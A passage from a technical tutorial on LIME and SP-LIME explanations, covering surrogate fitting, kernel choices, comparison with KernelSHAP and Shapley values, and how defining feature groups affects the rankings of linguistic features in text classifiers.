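# LIME and SP-LIME: ranking groups of input features in language-model predictions

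## What a local surrogate explanation is

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. It repeatedly removes parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small, readable model to the results. This small model is called a local surrogate because it imitates the larger model only on altered versions of that one input. SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") combines these explanations over many inputs. Researchers have used the two methods together to rank groups of linguistic features, such as readability measures or emotion words, by how much a text classifier depends on them.

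Suppose a classifier labels a Reddit post as stressed, and the writer or a clinician wants to know whether the post's emotion words or its sentence structure decided the label. Zanwar, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hybrid and Ensemble Models for Multiclass Prediction of Mental Health Status*, asked this kind of question about models that sort Reddit posts into stress, five diagnosed conditions such as depression, and a control class. Their stress posts averaged about 91 words and came from Turcan and McKeown's *Dreaddit* (2019), a dataset of posts that crowd workers labelled as stressful or not.

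A feature here is a property of the text expressed as a number. Zanwar and colleagues computed 436 features for every sentence and sorted them into eight groups. One group has 39 features based on emotion and sentiment lexicons, which are word lists that give each entry an emotional category or score. Another has 19 features that measure sentence structure, such as mean sentence length and the number of clauses per sentence.

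An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share of responsibility for an output. Few people could use 436 numbers per sentence, so the study attributed predictions to the eight feature groups instead. A feature group here is a set of features that the procedure switches on and off together and that share a single number. Anything an explanation treats as present or absent, such as a word, a sentence or a feature group, is called a component.

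Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME and SP-LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they deliberately separated components from features. A classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words but mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation still refers to words. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can express. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a rule that can't be expressed by listing which image patches are present or absent.

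### Querying the model

LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of the model it explains, which is why its name includes "model-agnostic". *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's developers, illustrates this with the sentence "I hate this movie". The method runs the model on fragments such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie", and records each output. If the output changes whenever "hate" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, the surrogate gives "hate" a large weight and the other words weights near zero.

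The surrogate imitates changes in one number, the target score, which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class. The surrogate's coefficient for a component is that component's LIME weight, positive if the component's presence raises the target score and negative if it lowers it. In an example from the same blog post, a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) assigned a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had LIME weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so the surrogate predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 for the message without them. The forest's own output fell to about that level when the words were removed.

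An answer about the stressed post would take the same form. In an invented example, the classifier gives the post a stress probability of 0.80, and LIME gives the emotion group a weight of 0.25 and the sentence-structure group a weight of 0.05. Switching off the emotion features should then lower the probability to roughly 0.55, while switching off the structural ones should barely change it. The result depends on what the procedure puts in place of the features it switches off. Zanwar and colleagues set all the values in the group to zero.

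### One prediction or a whole dataset

Those two weights would apply to only one post. Another writer may express stress in long, tangled sentences with few emotion words, and the order of the weights could well reverse. An explanation of a single prediction is local, and a description of the model's behaviour over a dataset is global. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters globally may be irrelevant to a given prediction, and vice versa.

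*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists LIME as a local method and SP-LIME as a global one. It also includes an intermediate level for explanations of a single output class. The rankings of Zanwar and colleagues arguably belong at that level, since the study reports a separate ranking for each condition.

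Ribeiro and colleagues, then at the University of Washington, built LIME to help people decide whether to act on a prediction, and SP-LIME to help them decide whether to deploy a model. LIME returns a short list of components with signed weights. SP-LIME returns a handful of inputs with their explanations, chosen to cover the important components with little repetition. To choose these inputs, SP-LIME first computes an importance score for every component from the sizes of its LIME weights across the dataset. Zanwar and colleagues based their rankings on this score, which the original method used mainly to pick examples.

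The 2016 paper shows why someone would want either output, using a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy dropped to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then removed many such words by hand and trained a second version. It scored lower on the newsgroups (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by newsgroup accuracy alone would have meant deploying the one that did worse on the web pages.

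### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Posting" is an absurd reason to call a message atheist, and the explanation was useful because it exposed this. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. When a model makes predictions for bad reasons, a faithful explanation should seem implausible.

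Ribeiro and colleagues created such a case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

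Explanations that look right are the harder problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because they would look sensible only when the answer was correct, but they would reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

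The stress classifier carries the same risk. Most readers would accept a ranking with emotion words at the top, even if the classifier actually relied on post length.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the two standards diverge in language models. It compared explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive in a dataset of sentence pairs. It also tested whether the words each explanation selected preserved the model's prediction better than random words did. Across three models, the correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could reliably detect correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak link remains possible. The explanations came from attention and gradient methods, which use the model's internals, so the study doesn't show how LIME would score on either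 standard.

Measuring faithfulness is difficult because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by training logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew which words were decisive. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for simple models whose features are words, but weaker evidence for large neural networks or for components that each bundle dozens of computed features. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

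### Three things called a language-model prediction

Any such question needs a definite model behind it, and the literature uses "prediction" for at least three different outputs.

The first is a class probability from a fine-tuned language model. The standard example is BERT, which Google researchers trained on large amounts of text. Developers train it further on labelled posts until it outputs a probability for each label. Its input is the text itself, split into words and word pieces. In *Dreaddit*, BERT with no additional features reached an F1 score of 0.81, while a model that combined short word sequences with computed features reached 0.77. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are stressful with the share of stressful posts that the model finds.

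A classifier fed with computed linguistic features receives the 436 numbers per sentence instead of the words. Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior*, built models of this type to predict personality traits from essays and forum posts. They used them as an interpretable baseline for their larger models and to measure the importance of each feature group. Such models are easier to interpret but less accurate. In the mental-health study by Zanwar and colleagues, the features-only classifier scored an F1 of 51.8% on stress, against 71.2% for BERT and 76.2% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same family. A hybrid that combined RoBERTa with the computed features scored 77.0%.

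A researcher can set a feature group to zero only in a model that takes the group as input, which rules out plain BERT. A ranking from the features-only classifier describes that weaker classifier and gives no direct information about how BERT handles the same posts. In the hybrid, zeroing the emotion features leaves the emotion words in the text, where the RoBERTa half still processes them, so the LIME weight captures only the part of their influence that comes through the computed features.

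The third output is text written by a large language model, such as a summary or an answer to a question. Madsen and colleagues note that an attribution can explain only one number at a time, so someone must first choose a score for the text. One option is to explain each generated word separately, although this may miss how the words depend on one another. Another is to compare whole texts. To check its attributions, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) prompts the model with only the selected source sentences and measures how much of the original output is preserved, either by semantic similarity or by whether one text logically supports the other. If the large model answers only "stressed" or "not stressed" and its interface gives the probability of each answer, the output is of the first kind.

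### Shapley values and the variants of LIME

The main alternative for dividing credit is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the target score when that component is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the components one at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the four axioms behind it: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable components receive equal credit, a component that never changes the score receives none, and credits add up when two games are combined. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of components (256 subsets for eight feature groups, over a million for twenty words), so practitioners often use Kernel SHAP, which approximates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to altered inputs, much as LIME does.

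In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found 21,343 papers citing the original LIME work by January 2025, and they classify 48 variants of the method. They divide the procedure into four steps: defining the components, generating the altered inputs, fitting the surrogate and presenting the result. Variants exist for every step, and many change more than one. For image explanations, DSEG-LIME uses a separate segmentation model to find more meaningful regions. SS-LIME replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them. BayLIME fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which can use prior knowledge. Anchors returns a rule instead of a list of weights. For example, a rule might state that the words "not bad" suffice for a positive label.

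Of the 48 variants in the survey, 23 aim to improve fidelity, meaning how well the surrogate matches the explained model, and 20 aim to improve stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when someone repeats the procedure or varies its settings. Only two, SS-LIME and AttentionLIME, are specific to text, though nine others handle text along with tables and images. Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of the methods. Many of the papers they covered compared a new variant only with the original LIME, so researchers have few direct comparisons to help them choose the best variant for ranking feature groups in text.

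## How LIME assigns weights within one text

LIME fits a small regression to altered versions of one text. Each row is an altered version, each column shows whether that version keeps a particular component, and the value to predict is the target score that the explained model (the classifier whose prediction is being explained) gives to that version. The regression coefficients are the LIME weights. They depend on the explained model, on which alterations LIME uses, and on how much each altered version counts in the regression.

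### Drawing masks and querying the model

LIME starts by splitting the text into components. By default, according to the official LIME package's documentation, it cuts at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, so "can't" becomes "can" and "t". All occurrences of a word form a single component, so LIME removes either all of them or none. A second setting gives each position its own weight and replaces removed words with a placeholder. The documentation reserves this setting for classifiers that use word order, which include BERT and its relatives.

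A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which components an altered text keeps. The original text has a mask of all ones. To draw a new mask for a text with d components, the software picks a number from 1 to d, each equally likely, and removes that many components at random. A post with 60 distinct words loses about 30 of them on average, so most altered texts are unnatural fragments.

The explained model then scores every altered text, which is usually the slowest step. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 altered texts took under three seconds on a laptop when the explained model was a random forest of 1,000 trees, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes. The time to explain one text depends on the number of queries, not on the size of the dataset, but a ranking over 1,000 posts at 5,000 queries each still requires five million queries.

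With only eight feature groups, random sampling is wasteful. A researcher could query all 256 masks with far fewer queries than the 5,000 in a default run. About 625 of those 5,000 would also use the same mask, the one that removes all eight groups.

### The objective and the proximity weights

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text x as the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

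where f is the explained model, G is the family of allowed surrogates, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered texts. Each altered text z has a mask z′, and the surrogate sees only the mask. The factor πₓ(z) is the proximity weight, which makes errors on lightly altered texts cost more than errors on heavily altered ones. It comes from an exponential kernel:

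πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance between the original and the altered text, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ restricts the fit to altered texts that have lost very little, while a large σ gives nearly all the altered texts equal weight.

The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more. Solving this exactly would mean trying every set of K components, and a post with 60 distinct words has about 75 billion sets of ten. They approximate the solution with K-Lasso. The Lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. As the Lasso penalty is reduced, components enter the model roughly in order of usefulness, and K-Lasso stops when K of them are in. It then refits those K by weighted least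 squares, because the Lasso penalty would otherwise leave their coefficients too small.

### What the text software does differently

Most published LIME weights for text come from software whose defaults differ slightly from those in the 2016 paper. The table draws on the package documentation and the source code of the official LIME repository.

| Setting | 2016 paper | Text software (default) |
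|---|---|---|
| Altered texts per explanation | 15,000 in the tests of faithfulness | 5,000, including the original |
| Distance D | cosine, suggested for text | cosine distance between masks, times 100 |
| Proximity weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2σ²) |
| Kernel width | tuned by cross-validation | 25 |
| Choosing K components | Lasso | forward selection if K is at most 6, otherwise the largest weights |
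| K | 10 in the tests of faithfulness | 10 |
| Final regression | least squares | ridge regression with penalty 1 |

Forward selection repeatedly adds the component that most improves the fit. For larger K, the software fits all the components together and keeps the K with the largest coefficients. The Lasso is still an option. With eight feature groups and the default K of ten, the selection step keeps all eight.

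Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, which pulls them all slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this hardly matters at the default settings, because the squared error is a sum of thousands of terms and the penalty is a sum of only a few dozen, one for each distinct word.

LIME's code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its default kernel width of 25 equals 0.25 on the ordinary cosine scale. Mardaoui and Garreau write this as ν = 0.25. An altered text that has lost s of its d components is at a distance of 1 − √(1 − s/d) from the original. At the default width, the altered text gets a proximity weight of 0.87 if it has lost a quarter of its components, 0.50 if it has lost half, 0.14 if it has lost three-quarters, and 0.0003 if it is empty.

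The weight therefore depends only on how many components are missing. Deleting "not" from a post moves it as far from the original as deleting "the", even though deleting "not" may reverse the meaning. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their experiments a word's weight changed sign as the width varied.

The routine for tables of numbers, which a researcher might use on a classifier that takes computed features, has different defaults. It first sorts each numerical feature into quartiles, then measures Euclidean distance and sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Interpreto, a newer library for explaining language models, uses 100 altered texts by default, with a perturbation probability of 0.5. Its default target score is the logit, the model's raw output before conversion to a probability. If researchers report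 only that they "used LIME", readers lack most of what they need to reproduce the weights.

### A worked example with three words

Take an invented post of three words, "completely hopeless tonight", and suppose that a classifier's stress probability follows the rule

f = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2AB + 0.15C

where A, B and C equal 1 if "hopeless", "completely" and "tonight" are present and 0 if they are absent. "Hopeless" raises the probability by 0.5 on its own. "Completely" adds 0.2, but only when there is a "hopeless" for it to strengthen. "Tonight" adds 0.15 whatever else is there. The letters could equally stand for three feature groups.

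LIME's linear surrogate must describe this rule with one number per word and has no term for the product AB. The table lists the true probability for all eight masks beside the predictions of two surrogates that differ only in how much weight each mask gets in the fit.

| A | B | C | True f | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
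| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If all eight masks count equally, each word's coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. The coefficient is 0.775 − 0.175 = 0.6 for "hopeless", 0.525 − 0.425 = 0.1 for "completely", and 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 for "tonight". The surrogate splits the 0.2 from the product evenly between the two words in that product, and its predictions are off by 0.05 on every mask.

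If the kernel is so narrow that only the full post and the three versions missing a single word count, their four scores determine the intercept and three coefficients exactly. Each coefficient is the drop in probability when its word is removed. "Hopeless" gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, "completely" gets 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2, and "tonight" gets 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, so "completely" now ranks above "tonight" instead of below it.

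Both orders are valid. Deleting "completely" from the original post lowers the probability by 0.2, more than deleting "tonight" does. Across all the fragments, many of which already lack "hopeless", deleting "completely" lowers the probability by only 0.1 on average. The narrow surrogate fits the original post perfectly but fails on texts far from it, giving the empty text a probability of −0.10.

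The software reports the usual measure of fit, R², which is the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for, with each altered text counted by its proximity weight. The equal-weights surrogate has an R² of about 0.975, so most users would consider a linear description adequate. It is adequate for predicting the scores, but the remaining 2.5% of the variation contains the interaction that decides which word comes second.

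### KernelSHAP is the same regression with another kernel

The Shapley values in this example are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.15, the same as the coefficients under equal weights. They match because no term in the rule requires more than two words. A term that applied only when all three words were present would add a third of its value to each word's Shapley value, but a quarter to each word's coefficient under equal weights.

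In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the kernel that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values for any model. They start from three requirements that only Shapley values satisfy together. Local accuracy means that the surrogate must reproduce the model's score for the original input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

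To obtain them from LIME's objective, Lundberg and Lee drop the complexity penalty and replace the exponential kernel with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where M is the number of components, k is how many of them the mask keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k. The formula is infinite for the full and the empty mask. In practice this forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both, and all the other masks share out what lies between. The method is KernelSHAP, and everything else about it is LIME's weighted linear regression.

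In the three-word example, the infinite weights change only the intercept, from 0.05 to 0.10. The surrogate then gives the full post its true probability of 0.95. The equal-weights surrogate gave it 0.90, a small violation of local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee observe that LIME's own settings are heuristic and do not generally recover the Shapley values, so LIME's weights can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

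The two kernels also define "near" differently. With eight components, KernelSHAP gives the same weight to a mask that keeps only one component as to a mask that removes only one, and about a twentieth of that weight to a mask that keeps four. LIME's default kernel gives a mask that removes one component about 27 times the weight of a mask that keeps only one. KernelSHAP therefore estimates what a component adds on average, starting from nothing, while LIME's estimate is closer to what the original text would lose without that component, especially when the kernel is narrow.

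An earlier account of this work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), concluded that the choice of kernel significantly affects how the regression assigns credit for non-linear effects. The three-word post is about the smallest example of this, because without the product AB every kernel would return the same three coefficients.

A mask's influence depends on how often it is drawn as well as on its kernel weight. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), which treats several explanation methods as ways of approximating a function locally, shows that drawing masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel is equivalent to drawing them uniformly and weighting the errors by that kernel. Similarly, LIME's text software by default draws the number of removed words uniformly, which gives masks unequal influence even if an infinitely wide kernel weights them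 all equally. In a 20-word text, each particular single-word deletion comes up about once in 400 draws, while each particular deletion of ten words comes up about once in 3.7 million.

KernelSHAP also differs from LIME on tables of numbers. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that KernelSHAP skips LIME's step of sorting numerical features into bins.

### What the weights converge to

With random masks, two runs on the same text give slightly different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of altered texts grows, the weights settle on fixed values, although their guarantee calls for sample sizes that rise steeply with the length of the text. They also derived those values. For word j in a text with d distinct words, the limit is

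βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁ · E[π f] + σ₂ · E[π zⱼ f] + σ₃ · (sum over k ≠ j of E[π zₖ f]) }

E is the average over all texts the sampler could produce, f is the model's score on such a text, π is the text's proximity weight, and zⱼ is 1 if the text keeps word j and 0 if it doesn't. The formula combines the average weighted score over all these texts, the same average with texts that lack word j counted as zero, and the corresponding average for each of the other words. The numbers c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on d and the kernel width, so the explained model affects the result only through the averages.

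The formula becomes readable when the kernel is very wide and the text is long. Up to a constant factor and errors of order 1/d, the weight of word j is then

E[f | word j present] − (1/d) · (sum over k ≠ j of E[f | word k present])

A word gets a large weight if the model's average score among texts that keep it is well above the average among texts that keep some other word. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "hopeless" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 1 among texts that keep "hopeless" and about two-thirds among texts that keep some other given word, because texts that keep any given word have usually lost fewer words overall. Multiplying the difference of one-third by the constant, 3, gives "hopeless" the correct weight of 1.

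The errors of order 1/d matter when the components are feature groups, because there are so few groups. At the default width, the full formula gives the three-word post weights of about 0.617 for "hopeless", 0.117 for "completely" and 0.115 for "tonight", so the last two are nearly equal. An interaction that doesn't involve "tonight" lowers its weight by 0.035. If the post had five more components with no effect, the same formula would give "completely" 0.13 and "tonight" 0.15. Splitting the features into more groups can therefore separate two groups that had nearly equal weights, even if the new groups have no effect.

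#### Linearity

The limit is linear in the explained model, so if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this on two random forests: the combined model's weights matched the summed weights apart from sampling noise. A forest averages its trees' outputs, so its LIME weights are the averages of the trees' weights. The same holds for an ensemble that averages several classifiers' probabilities.

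This result does not cover two common situations. First, Mardaoui and Garreau left out the step that keeps only K components, and that step can select different words for the sum than for its parts. Second, linearity applies to the target score itself, but a neural classifier adds up evidence internally and then converts the total into a probability with a nonlinear function. The LIME weights for the probability may therefore not add up even when the evidence does, which is one argument for explaining logits instead.

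#### Small decision trees

For decision trees that check whether certain words are present, Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for the weights. Their example tree outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The formula gives large weights to these three words and weights near zero to the others. In 100 runs at default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME's weights agreed with the formula.

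Words near the root of the tree get more weight. For a long text and a wide kernel, the formula gives "food" about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each, compared with Shapley values of 0.67 and 0.17. LIME and KernelSHAP would rank these words identically, so a reader who cared only about order could use either.

#### Linear models

Mardaoui and Garreau's other case is a linear model over TF-IDF values. TF-IDF scores a word highly if it is frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection, and the version used here rescales each text so that its squared values sum to one. For such a model, the LIME weight of word j is approximately

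1.36 × (the model's coefficient for word j) × (the word's TF-IDF value in the text)

The factor exceeds 1 because rescaling raises the TF-IDF values of the remaining words when LIME removes others, so a remaining word contributes more on average than it did in the original text. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the approximation for an infinitely wide kernel, but it closely matched LIME's output at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

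A LIME weight is therefore not an estimate of the model's coefficient. Suppose one word has a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3, and another has a coefficient of 3 and a value of 0.1. Their LIME weights are about 0.82 and 0.41, so the word with the smaller coefficient gets the larger weight. This is sensible for an explanation of one text, because a word with a large coefficient contributes little if it barely appears in the text.

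Feature groups behave similarly in the simplest case. If a model's score is a weighted sum of computed features, and switching a group off sets its features to zero, the group's LIME weight is the sum of each feature's coefficient times its value, apart from slight shrinkage due to ridge regression. There is no factor of 1.36, because setting one group to zero doesn't change the values in the others.

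These results show that LIME does something reasonable on models simple enough to check by hand. The large-sample formula also describes the weights that LIME would settle on for BERT, because its algebra needs only a bounded score for every altered text. For BERT, though, the only way to work out the averages in the formula is to run the model on the altered texts.

### The 2016 recall test

In the best-known test of LIME's weights, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that simple classifiers had used. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. The result held for both logistic regressions and decision trees on both sets of reviews.

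The LIME paper compares the method with a greedy procedure that removes the word contributing most to the prediction, then the next, until the prediction changes. The greedy procedure did about as well as a gradient-based baseline on logistic regression, but much worse on decision trees, because removing one word often doesn't change a tree's output. If a review contains "food", "about" and "everything", for example, the tree described above outputs 1 whichever single word is removed. LIME removes many words at once, so it reaches fragments in which each word matters, though an extremely narrow kernel would eliminate this advantage.

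The test conditions suited LIME. Each explanation listed ten words, the most that a classifier could use for any review, so it could include every word the classifier used. The classifiers and the surrogate both used the presence of words and ignored their order. LIME used 15,000 altered texts for each explanation, three times the software's default, and its kernel width was tuned for the task.

A fine-tuned language model meets none of these conditions. It processes words in order, combines them in ways that depend on context, and may use every word in a post. There is no short list of truly used words for an explanation to recover. The fragments are also unlike anything in the model's training data, whereas a classifier that only checks which words are present handles a fragment as easily as a sentence.

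Ribeiro and colleagues ran one test on less transparent models, including a random forest that received averaged word embeddings. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each review, and recorded whether the model's prediction changed. A simulated user then tried to predict this from the LIME weights alone, by subtracting the weights of the untrustworthy words in the explanation. LIME scored higher than the three alternatives for all four types of model on both collections. This supports adding up the weights to predict the effect of removing many features at once. But the simulated user had to predict only whether the predicted class would change, so the individual weights could still be quite inaccurate.

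Recall also doesn't depend on the order in which a surrogate ranks the words. In the three-word example, the equal-weights surrogate and the narrow one both include all three words, so each would score 100%, even though one ranks "completely" second and the other ranks "tonight" second.

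## Defining a feature group and removing it

Before running LIME, a researcher has to decide which parts of the input will share one weight and what to give the model in place of a removed part. Either decision can change the ranking, even if the model, text and kernel stay the same.

### Kinds of group

A component can be a single word, a phrase, a sentence, a section of a long prompt, or a family of computed features, like the eight in the study by Zanwar and colleagues. Larger components keep together words whose meanings depend on each other. If a review calls a film "not bad", word-level LIME produces some texts that contain "bad" without "not", which a sentiment classifier should score as negative. If "not bad" is one component, LIME keeps or removes both words together. Removing whole sentences leaves the others grammatical, although a pronoun may lose the noun it refers to.

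Ribeiro and colleagues grouped image inputs this way, using patches of similar pixels as components. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives two reasons for doing so: removing one pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully, and having fewer components reduces the amount of computation. In its formal definition, the model keeps every feature that belongs to at least one of the groups a mask selects.

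If the groups don't overlap, each mask keeps or removes whole groups, so a group's weight doesn't show how the individual features in it affect the prediction. Suppose one emotion feature adds 0.3 to a post's stress probability and another in the same group subtracts 0.3. The group's weight would be about zero, although the model relies heavily on both features.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) sorted the inputs of a car-insurance model into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted probability of a claim the most. They found this unsurprising, since she drove 27 miles to work and two of her children drove. But the group had 13 features, and a single value for the whole group doesn't show which of them mattered.

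### A group's weight and the sum of its members' weights

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a post contains "hopeless" (A) or "worthless" (B), and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output for a post that contains both words.

| Masks that count in the fit | Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum | Weight of A and B as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks, equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the full post and single removals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

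With equal weighting, the average output is 1 when word A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so A gets a score of 0.5, and so does B. If only single removals count, both words get 0, because the output stays at 1 while the other word remains. Removing both words as a group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the group gets 1.

In the first row, the word weights add up to the group's weight only because there are two words. If any one of three words is enough, equal weighting gives each word 0.25, for a total of 0.75. With ten such words, the total is about 0.02, while the group's weight is still 1. Stressed writers probably repeat themselves like this, so adding up word weights could badly understate how much a classifier depends on emotion words.

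Adding the weights of single words can also overstate the effect of removing them together. If the model outputs 1 when both A and B are present and 0 otherwise, removing either word alone lowers the output by 1, so each word gets a weight of 1. The weights sum to 2, but removing both words lowers the output by only 1.

#### Grouped Shapley values

Shapley values always share out the full total, but they too can change with the grouping. Jullum and colleagues keep the usual formula and replace features with groups. For G groups, the value of group Gᵢ is

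φ(Gᵢ) = sum over T of [ |T|! · (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] · ( v(T ∪ Gᵢ) − v(T) )

Here T runs over all sets of the other groups, |T| is the number of groups in T, and v(T) is the expected prediction when only the features in T are known. Going from 50 features to five groups reduces the number of terms in the sum by a factor of more than 10¹³.

The alternative is to calculate a Shapley value for every feature and add up the values within each group. Jullum and colleagues proved that the two results agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They note that real data rarely meet these conditions.

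*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) explains why a group's credit can differ from the sum of its features' credits. Its measure is global and divides up a model's accuracy instead of one prediction, but the algebra is similar. Interactions within a group don't contribute to the difference, nor do interactions between two features in different groups. Interactions of three or more features that span groups generally do. Suppose an interaction among two emotion features and one structural feature adds 0.6 to a score. If the credit is divided among the features, each gets 0.2, so the emotion features total 0.4. If it is divided between the two groups, each group gets 0.3.

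Jullum and colleagues compared both calculations on ten simulated features. In a linear model, adding products of features from different groups had little effect on the gap between the two results, but correlation between the groups widened it. In a model with curved pairwise interactions between groups, the gap was large even when the features were independent. This is surprising because pairwise terms should cancel. Sampling error in the estimates may explain part of the gap.

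### Group sizes, overlaps and boundaries

A larger group has more features that could affect the prediction, so some researchers divide a group's score by its number of features. Au and colleagues tested this on simulated data with six features in one group and two in the other. The outcome depended equally on two features from the larger group and one from the smaller. In a random forest, the larger group's grouped score was about twice the smaller group's, which is correct. Dividing by size would rank the smaller group first, because the larger group's score would be divided by six even though only two of its features affect the outcome.

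The undivided score measures how much the model depends on a whole group of features, which is usually the purpose of ranking linguistic groups. Dividing the score by the number of features in the group gives an average per feature. Readers need the group sizes to tell whether a high rank comes from a few strong features or many weak ones.

#### Features that belong to two groups

Mean sentence length could belong to a readability group, a sentence-structure group, or both. If it belongs to both, the masking rule must specify whether the feature stays when only one group is present. Under the union rule above, it stays unless both groups are absent. Its effect then has the same form as the either-A-or-B model, and removing one group at a time attributes none of that effect to either group. If the feature is instead removed whenever either group is absent, removing one group at a time attributes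 the full effect to each group, which counts it twice.

Adding up members' values has a similar problem. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that these sums no longer match the total if groups overlap or leave some features out. To fix this, it puts the leftover features in a residual group and rescales all the group values.

Groups can also contain overlapping information without sharing a feature. A readability index is often calculated partly from sentence length, so removing the structural features leaves much of their information in the readability group. Au and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which one group was almost a copy of another, and a third was unrelated to both. When they shuffled one group's values across the dataset, the model's error rose by 2.64 and 2.57 for the near-copies and by 1.75 for the third group. When they instead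 dropped a group and retrained the model, the error hardly changed for either near-copy but rose by 1.01 for the third group.

LIME never retrains the model, so its weights are more like the shuffling scores. They describe what the existing model uses and don't establish which features a new model could do without.

#### Who draws the boundaries

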